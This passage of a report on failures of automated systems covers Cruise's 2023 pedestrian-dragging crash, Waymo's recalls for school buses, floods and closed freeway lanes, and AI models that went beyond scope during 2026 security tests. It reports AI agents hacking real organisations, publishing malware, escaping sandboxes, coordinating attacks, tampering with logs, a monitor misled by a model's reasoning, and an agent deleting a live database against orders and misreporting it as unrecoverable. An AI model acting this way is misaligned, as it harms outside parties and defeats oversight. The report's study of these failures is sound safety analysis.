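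The practical drawbacks are harder to estimate. A stopped robotaxi can delay an ambulance, and the city had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews and blocking streets. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to move its cars out of the way quickly. Remote operators also make mistakes. Cruise first classed this crash as minor, based on reports from its remote staff, although one of them later recalled seeing the woman on the car's bonnet. A remote check would need a specific question, such as "where is the person now?", and the car would have to stay still if the operator could not answer it.

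### The recall

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its detection of people near or underneath a car. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event, and cited the fleet's overall safety record. That record was relevant to how often such a crash might happen, but rarity is a poor reason to leave a known and severe fault in place.

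Cruise filed a recall on 2 November 2023 for all 950 of its driving systems. It described the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should have stayed still, which could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise had developed a software update that would have kept the robotaxi stationary on 2 October, and promised to install it before any car drove without a human again.

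Like Uber's replay, this shows that the update works on the input that triggered the failure. The public description leaves unclear whether the software now detects people under the car, judges the location of an impact better, or stays still more often. Any of these changes would have fixed the original case, but they would perform differently if a cyclist fell under the rear wheels, for example. Cruise had not resumed driverless service when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so there is no record from that service of how the update handles other cases.

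### What Cruise told others

Other companies and regulators can learn from a crash only if they know what happened. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video over a faulty internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. It also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, and left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview any of them.

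California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon paused driverless operations everywhere. Vogt resigned, and the company laid off 24% of its staff (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)). Cruise also communicated poorly internally. A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but the wider crisis team was first told about the movement at 3:45 a.m., by an engineer who had worked it out from the car's data.

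### An "insane hypothetical"

Cruise employees used this phrase for the idea that their software should have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash. The phrase fairly describes the whole sequence. Crash records do include people who are knocked down by one vehicle and then hit by another, but a developer who read them would be unlikely to come up with the combination of a woman crossing against the light, a Nissan that carries her over its roof, and a map error in the next lane. This trigger was much harder to foresee than the jaywalker in Tempe.

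The situation after the impact was much easier to foresee. A person can end up under a car after falling off a bicycle, slipping on ice or stepping out from behind a van, and a developer can plan for this without predicting the cause. San Francisco's fire crew freed the woman with heavy rescue tools, which fire services keep because people do get trapped under vehicles. NHTSA's 2017 guidance for developers listed a car's behaviour after a crash as one of 12 safety elements, but gave little detail on how to handle it.

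The Tempe crash was a more specific precedent. The Volvo's seat-belt system reacted 1.7 seconds after the car hit the woman, which the NTSB attributed to the car making contact with her again. The agency published that finding almost four years before the San Francisco crash.

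## Waymo, 2024 to 2026: repeated recalls over closed roads, floods and police signals

Cruise left the robotaxi business before another crash in driverless service could test its repaired software. Waymo kept most of its service running after each recall, so its record gives some evidence of how well the repairs worked. The company filed eight recalls with NHTSA between February 2024 and November 2026.

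| Filed | What the cars met | What they did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A pickup truck on tow, facing backwards and at an angle | Two cars misjudged its path and hit it | 444 | Software |
| June 2024 | A utility pole at the edge of an alley | One car hit it at low speed | 672 | Software and maps |
| May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Several cars hit them | 1,212 | Software |
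| 10 December 2025 (25E-084) | School buses with lights flashing or stop arm out | Stopped or slowed, then drove on too early | 3,067 | Software |
| 6 May 2026 (26E-026) | A flooded lane on a faster road | Slowed but did not stop | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy to follow |
| 12 June 2026 (26E-035) | Construction zones on freeways | Drove in at speed | 3,871 | Software, maps and more remote help |
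| 19 November 2026 (26E-086) | Closed freeway lanes | Entered and kept driving | 4,488 | No permanent remedy yet; no driverless freeway trips |
| 19 November 2026 | A police officer directing traffic by hand | Failed to stay stopped | 4,488 | Software |

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also counts the school-bus recall as the fourth in two years. The vehicle numbers mostly reflect the growth of the fleet, and they can't be added up because the same cars appear in several rows. Press counts differ partly because outlets reuse old figures. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave the June figure, 3,871 vehicles, for November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls.

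The recalls up to May 2025 were about objects that the cars hit. Later recalls were mostly about rules and warnings that the cars failed to follow, usually without hitting anything.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but in autumn 2025 some started moving again while the arm was still out.

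Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

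These cars had encountered school buses before. As with Grok in July 2025, the inputs stayed much the same, but an update made the system fail on them more often (the f_k changed). Waymo could have checked for this before release by replaying recorded encounters with school buses through the new software. It may have done so, but the report does not describe its tests.

Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes in that city alone, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Both figures can be correct, since police don't cite every illegal pass and some passes may have had another cause. In one Austin case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed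 in front of it was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended" (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*).

A year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is hidden and that the inquiry is not a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

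The fact that most of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the update may have been much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before it and 21 in the ten months after, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to about two. Still, the fault Waymo described was probably not the only one. Its engineers found it while studying *increased* rates of passing school buses, which suggests that the cars had sometimes done this before the September release. Fixing the fault introduced in that release would not have removed the earlier causes.

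### Floods, and a smaller domain as a remedy

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. The defect was therefore in how the car responded to the water it had detected.

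Waymo changed the cars' operational design domain the same day, using weather-related controls and new maps to keep them away from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Like Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations, this makes the risky input rarer without improving how the system handles it. The restriction can be introduced quickly because nobody has to find the software fault first. It also doesn't depend on the car recognising deep water, because a forecast and a map can keep the car away before a road floods.

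The restriction covers only floods that someone can predict. A burst water main can flood a fast road on a dry day, and a car that reached it might still drive into the water. NHTSA therefore treated the restriction as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

The Austin school district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction, which was to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo would have lost a few hours of service on school days, but the restriction would have reduced illegal passes whatever their cause, including causes its engineers had not found.

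### Construction zones, April to June 2026

Waymo tested its cars on California freeways for years before it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into construction zones. The roadworks had been planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

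On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). Software that gives too much weight to avoiding merging traffic may steer into an empty lane behind a row of cones.

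Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

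### November 2026

The cars soon entered closed lanes again. Reported totals differ, partly because some cover only the autumn and some leave out the last three cars. The tally below combines the recall filings and press accounts of them.

| Date | Place | Entries into closed lanes or zones | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Began a review on 20 April |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of closures |
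| 18 May | Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving, then filed the June recall |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not stated in press accounts | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 | Stopped freeway service, then filed the November recall |

According to the recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that a road crew had closed with cones. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes behind them. According to Rivers, the car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

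California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The order became public on 17 November, so some reports seem to date it a week late. A spokesman told KQED that driverless freeway operation posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, so the regulator was judging Waymo's fixes as well as the incidents themselves. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets too.

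Waymo filed both recalls on 19 November. It said none of the closed-lane events had caused a collision or an injury and that it was still working on a remedy. The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished installing a correction for this problem on 6 November.

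The Waymo apparently stopped waiting when a van passed between it and the officer who had told it to wait, whereas a human driver would have kept waiting. This suggests that its software gave the instruction too little weight once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had a related weakness in 2018, when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. NHTSA had already warned the industry about automated vehicles interfering with first responders in July 2026, before the Waymo incident.

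### Whether the repairs covered the failure class

Cars with the June remedy still drove into coned-off lanes, though the remedy may have helped. Waymo's cars made 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts are hard to compare because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring and the fleet was larger by autumn. Without the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, nobody outside the company can tell whether the failure rate fell.

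Waymo described the problem more broadly each time. In April it worked on ramp closures and planned roadworks, in June on freeway construction zones, and in November on closed freeway lanes in general. Even the last description may not cover the traffic break, which had no cones or roadworks.

The class could be wider still. In the school-bus fault, the software put not blocking a priority vehicle ahead of staying stopped. In the construction zones, it sometimes put avoiding other hazards ahead of obeying the cones. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman because its software gave priority to clearing the lane. Each of these aims is sensible in ordinary traffic. If the shared cause is that a routine aim can outweigh a temporary order to stop or keep out, other inputs in the class would include a flagger holding up a stop sign while an ambulance approaches from behind, or a police officer blocking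 a green light while other drivers honk. Waymo's filings don't establish that the faults are related. The reports on school buses, floods and construction zones leave the cause field blank, although they partly explain the causes elsewhere on the form.

### Cones, flaggers and gestures

Temporary arrangements on roads are hard to list in advance because their meaning depends on how people combine the parts. One cone in a lane may mark a pothole to steer around. Thirty cones in a diagonal line close the lane, and a stack of cones on the verge means nothing. A gap in the line may be an entrance for works lorries or the place where a car knocked a cone over. A test programme can include every type of cone and still miss the arrangement that a crew puts out when it is short of cones.

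These cone arrangements also contradict the car's other information. The map and painted lines show an open lane, and the lane may be empty. Although the map and lines are usually right, the software has to let a few cones override them, without stopping for every cone left behind by mistake.

Gestures are harder to interpret in some respects. An officer's raised palm may be meant for the car in front, and a wave can mean "go", "hurry up" or "not you". The order also still applies after the officer stops moving, so a single camera image may not show it.

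Planned closures are easier to avoid because road authorities can tell a fleet operator about them in advance, and the operator can route its cars elsewhere. Nobody announces traffic breaks in advance, so Waymo can avoid every traffic break on a freeway only by keeping its cars off the freeway, as it is now doing.

A more general rule could help with cone arrangements that nobody has listed. The car could treat any line of cones as a barrier unless a person or a clear sign directs it through. The car would sometimes get stuck behind cones left over from finished roadwork, and a stationary car on a freeway is itself a danger. As a compromise, the car could slow down and contact a remote operator, but this would only work if it detects the cones in time.

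### Safer on average

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, adjusted for the streets its cars use most. A 2024 comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had.

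Waymo took part in both comparisons, but the differences are too large for modest errors in the benchmark to explain. There is much less evidence on deaths alone, because they are so rare that comparing them takes hundreds of millions of miles, as Kalra and Paddock showed. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, argues that a low overall rate does not excuse negligent driving in particular situations or a transfer of risk to vulnerable people.

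The average and the recalls are compatible partly because the crash statistics don't count most of these failures. A car that passes a school bus or drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the record. The outcome was harmless each time, perhaps because the car's other safeguards worked or because nobody was in the way.

The other reason is that closed lanes are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles, including an average of 0.01 crashes in closed lanes. Robotaxis have two over the same distance, one in ordinary traffic and one in a closed lane. They have 90% fewer serious crashes overall but are a hundred times as dangerous to road crews. Passengers get nearly all the benefit, while the crews face an extra risk they didn't choose.

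In this example, a freeway ban could increase total crashes. If a tenth of the miles are on freeways and human drivers take over those miles, the humans would have about two serious crashes there, compared with 1.1 for the robotaxis. The ban would protect road crews but somewhat increase the risk to everyone else on the freeway. A regulator might reasonably accept that, particularly if the company can fix the fault within months.

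Waymo's benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, so the 95% figure doesn't show that its cars are safer than human drivers there, though they may well be. California therefore did not have to weigh its decision against a proven safety benefit on freeways.

Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a scene that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. Two cars hit the same towed truck in December 2023, and three entered the same closure near Burlingame. If one human driver in a thousand misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right. Waymo can, however, correct every car within days, and it could close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car made a mistake.

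Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Neither Waymo nor the state has published a numerical standard. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without an error. The closures would have to differ, because a hundred cars passing the same cones test little more than one arrangement. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. If it records what the car would have done each time the specialist takes over, those drives could supply some of the 3,000 without relying on the software to protect road crews.

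## Claude models that reached real systems during security tests, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its Claude models had got into real organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. No consumer was using the models at the time. Anthropic's earlier alignment testing, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, had missed the problem because it had never included the situation these models encountered.

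Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model gets an invented scenario and has to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag, from another machine. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises in all four incidents. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet. The prompts didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the filters that block hacking in its released products.

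Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions. In August it found a fourth incident among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

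### The four incidents

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied its user records and apparently deleted an account. The same company was mistaken for the target in four runs of the exercise.

Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that check new packages. The model then entered one firm's database.

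Partway through a security test, the test environment shut down the machine that an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was targeting, because 24 hours had passed. The model searched elsewhere, mistook strangers' machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It then got into an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

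### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that nothing they could reach was real, and their written reasoning mostly repeated this. Good exercises also use realistic targets, so a convincing company website did not prove that the target was real. Anthropic was somewhat reassured by the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, because it had stopped without being prompted.

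By September Anthropic had changed its view and blamed two kinds of misalignment as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when that could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

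A model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts, can leave out things that influence the action. To check Mythos 5's reasoning, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the incident.

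Part of that gap is reasonable, since the copies had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access. But even a model that starts out 99% sure that everything is simulated should change its estimate as evidence accumulates. If each result is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, the probability that the system is real should be slightly above 50% after seven results and above 99% after 14. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats each result as independent, and a simulation that can fake one website can probably fake several. Still, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet.

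Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model said they might about 88% of the time shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, but close to 0% of the time by the time it published. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Tools for reading the model's internal activity found only weak signs that it doubted its own account.

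### Changing one input at a time

Anthropic's most informative method was *resampling*. Researchers stop a recorded run just before a harmful step, change one thing the model has read, and let the model continue many times. They compare how often it takes the step with and without the change. Li and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a chatbot's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". For the car-park camera, the equivalent would be removing the snow from one character at a time in the photograph of the misread plate.

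For Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared four versions of the transcript.

| What Anthropic added | Any action against the real company | Changes to data, attempts to get past access controls, or scans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

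The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If that number is right, the first two rows differ by one replay, and by the rule of three, the true rate behind the zero could be as high as about 6%.

More proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which had already written that it was. Its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and questioned this only 1.5% of the time in replays of key moments. When Anthropic asked who exactly had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission.

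When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, realistic details raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these details. When a line stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 did not publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

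Reminders soon lost much of their effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message limiting it to the systems named in the task. The rate fell to 55% when one of its own turns followed the message, and to 40% when three did. Similarly, Bing Chat's own earlier replies probably helped to keep a quarrel going. An instruction at the start of a run might work better, because the model would read it before it had a plan to continue. But the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a single instruction might not hold throughout.

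When Anthropic added an instruction that the internal research model could end a broken task without penalty, the model stopped in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

Resampling also made this model much less reassuring than Anthropic had found it in July. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. If a model that continues once is likely to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

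The absolute rates should be treated with caution because each replay starts after hours of earlier conduct, some of it harmful, which itself encourages the model to continue. The edited text and simulated responses also may not match what a real system would return. Other language models graded the results, so Anthropic trusts the comparisons more than the individual percentages. For Opus 4.7, it also studied the most aggressive of the four runs. Resampling can confirm that an input mattered only if researchers already suspected it, because they can test only the edits they think of.

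### A simulated replication

Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, to see how models behave from a fresh start. Another AI model simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

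The 82% figure is not an estimate of the rate in real use, because the simulation pushed the models towards misconduct and Anthropic doesn't know how often real tasks are both impossible and unclear about what is allowed. The newer models also took severe actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so those actions are weak evidence of what they would do in a real setting.

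However, Mythos 5 had written the same thing on the real internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations run separately by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

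The improvement in newer models is also uneven. Anthropic gave other models the research model's transcript up to the point just before it began attacking its neighbours. The older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, while Opus 5 almost never did.

### What the earlier tests had left out

Anthropic writes that its testing before release "did not anticipate" these incidents but now covers them. Earlier tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no solution within its scope.

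A decision about training probably made matters worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model on those tasks only for accepting failure. The training for the other left these tasks out and also penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version, and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice in April 2025, when it gave more weight to users' approval of a flattering model than to its testers' unease.

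Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. The severity of its biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic has added three kinds of scenario to its standard pre-release tests: exercises with no permitted solution, tasks that tempt a model to leave its *sandbox* (the closed environment it runs in), and a simplified version of OpenAI's incident. It is also preparing tests that run for thousands of turns.

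Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testers should check that the network is closed and that each exercise can be solved. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about what the model can access. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a false claim that the model has no access gives it a reason to explain away evidence that it does.

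Anthropic also wants monitors to stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. In a test on the recorded incidents, its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and other messages, the monitor flagged about half.

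Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also from METR, assesses a different document and is based on that document alone.

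### Similar incidents elsewhere

UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026. It reports that it ran one security exercise 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

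AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had not told them to stay off the internet. A misconfigured network therefore cannot explain what happened there, but unclear limits might.

The AISI exercise also shows that a failure can look very rare across a large collection of tests but be common in the few that create the right conditions. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, more than one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The figures cover different models and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable.

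OpenAI's incident was much larger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that its agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

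The message board changed the agents' inputs because once one agent found something that worked, the others could read about it, as participants could on the 4chan thread about Tay. Greenblatt writes that the agents developed a way to cheat on their security test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its four incidents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

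UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to an incident in which a Meta model also reportedly hacked another company during testing. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, entirely in simulation and without its security filters. The model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, so newer models do not always do better on this kind of test.

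### Agents in ordinary use

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its usual filters are on. Anthropic's own tests give some reason to doubt that the lack of such an instruction makes the behaviour unlikely. In simulated programming and data tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its sandbox in about 60% of runs, and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

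Milder failures have also occurred outside security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

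In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. In the exchange that Lemkin posted online, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty database results. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

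The empty results may have triggered the failure, but the agent's explanation is weak evidence that they did, just as Claude's reasoning was weak evidence of what it believed. Replit could have tested the explanation by replaying the session with normal results.

Lemkin had ordered the agent to stop making changes, but nothing prevented it from deleting live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases protects against far more than the input that triggered this failure, because an agent working on the development copy cannot destroy live data, whatever it misreads. It does not make the agent follow an order to stop, so a customer who connects the agent to the live database still has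 to rely on it to follow instructions.

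## Which of these inputs could have been foreseen

After several of these failures, someone at the company said the input had been very hard to predict, and critics called it obvious. They often meant different things by "the input". Peter Lee, defending Microsoft, meant one command that Tay obeyed, while his critics meant hostile users in general.

The table therefore lists the exact input separately from the kind of input, and what was publicly known separately from what the developer's own staff or documents had named. Where an update caused the failure, "before release" means before the update. A test counts as quick if it would have taken about a week or less. "Unknown" means the published evidence does not settle the question.

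| Case | Exact input on record before release? | Its kind on record? | Named by the developer's staff or documents? | Cheap to test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | No | Yes: some users were certain to be Black | Unknown | Probably, unless the error was rare |
| Tesla, crossing trailers | Yes: a 2011 industry report on crossing vehicles | Yes | Partly: Tesla had considered inattentive drivers | Fairly: a dummy vehicle on a track |
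| Tesla, parked emergency vehicles | Unknown | Yes: Volvo's manual for the 2016 XC90 | Unknown | Fairly: a parked dummy on a track |
| Tay, 2016 | No | Yes: Coca-Cola's campaign in 2015 | Unknown: Microsoft never published its list of abuses | Yes: minutes with a list of commands |
| Uber, 2018 | Yes: federal crash statistics | Yes | Yes: Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers | Yes: it already had motorised dummies |
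| Bing Chat, 2023 | Probably: a forum complaint in November 2022 | Yes: people had chatted with Tay and XiaoIce for fun | Unknown whether the team saw the complaint | Yes: a few dozen testers for two hours |
| Cruise, 2023 | No | Yes: the NTSB's report on Tempe | Unknown | Fairly: a dummy on a track |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | No | Yes: data voids and pranks | Yes: Google warned users about data voids | Yes: a few hundred invented questions |
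| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes: the A/B test included ordinary conversations | Yes: Replika's users | Yes: the Model Spec and at least one employee | Yes: a hundred bad business ideas |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes: posts already on X | Yes: Tay | Unknown | Yes: a replay of old posts |
| Replit, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably: sessions on a disposable database |
| Waymo, school buses | Yes | Yes | Yes: the software had a rule about them | Yes: a replay of recorded encounters |
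| Waymo, floods | Unknown | Yes: California's 2023 permit for Drive Pilot excluded flooded roads | Yes: the cars already slowed for deep water | Unknown |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Partly: planned roadworks, but not each row of cones | Yes: the same permit excluded construction zones | Yes, at least from April 2026 | One layout, yes; thousands, no |
| Waymo, police signals | Unknown | Yes: NHTSA's warning in July 2026 | Unknown | Probably: an actor and a van on a track |
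| Claude, 2026 | No | Partly: tasks with no permitted solution | Partly: Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on such tasks | Yes for the open network, less so for the models' behaviour |

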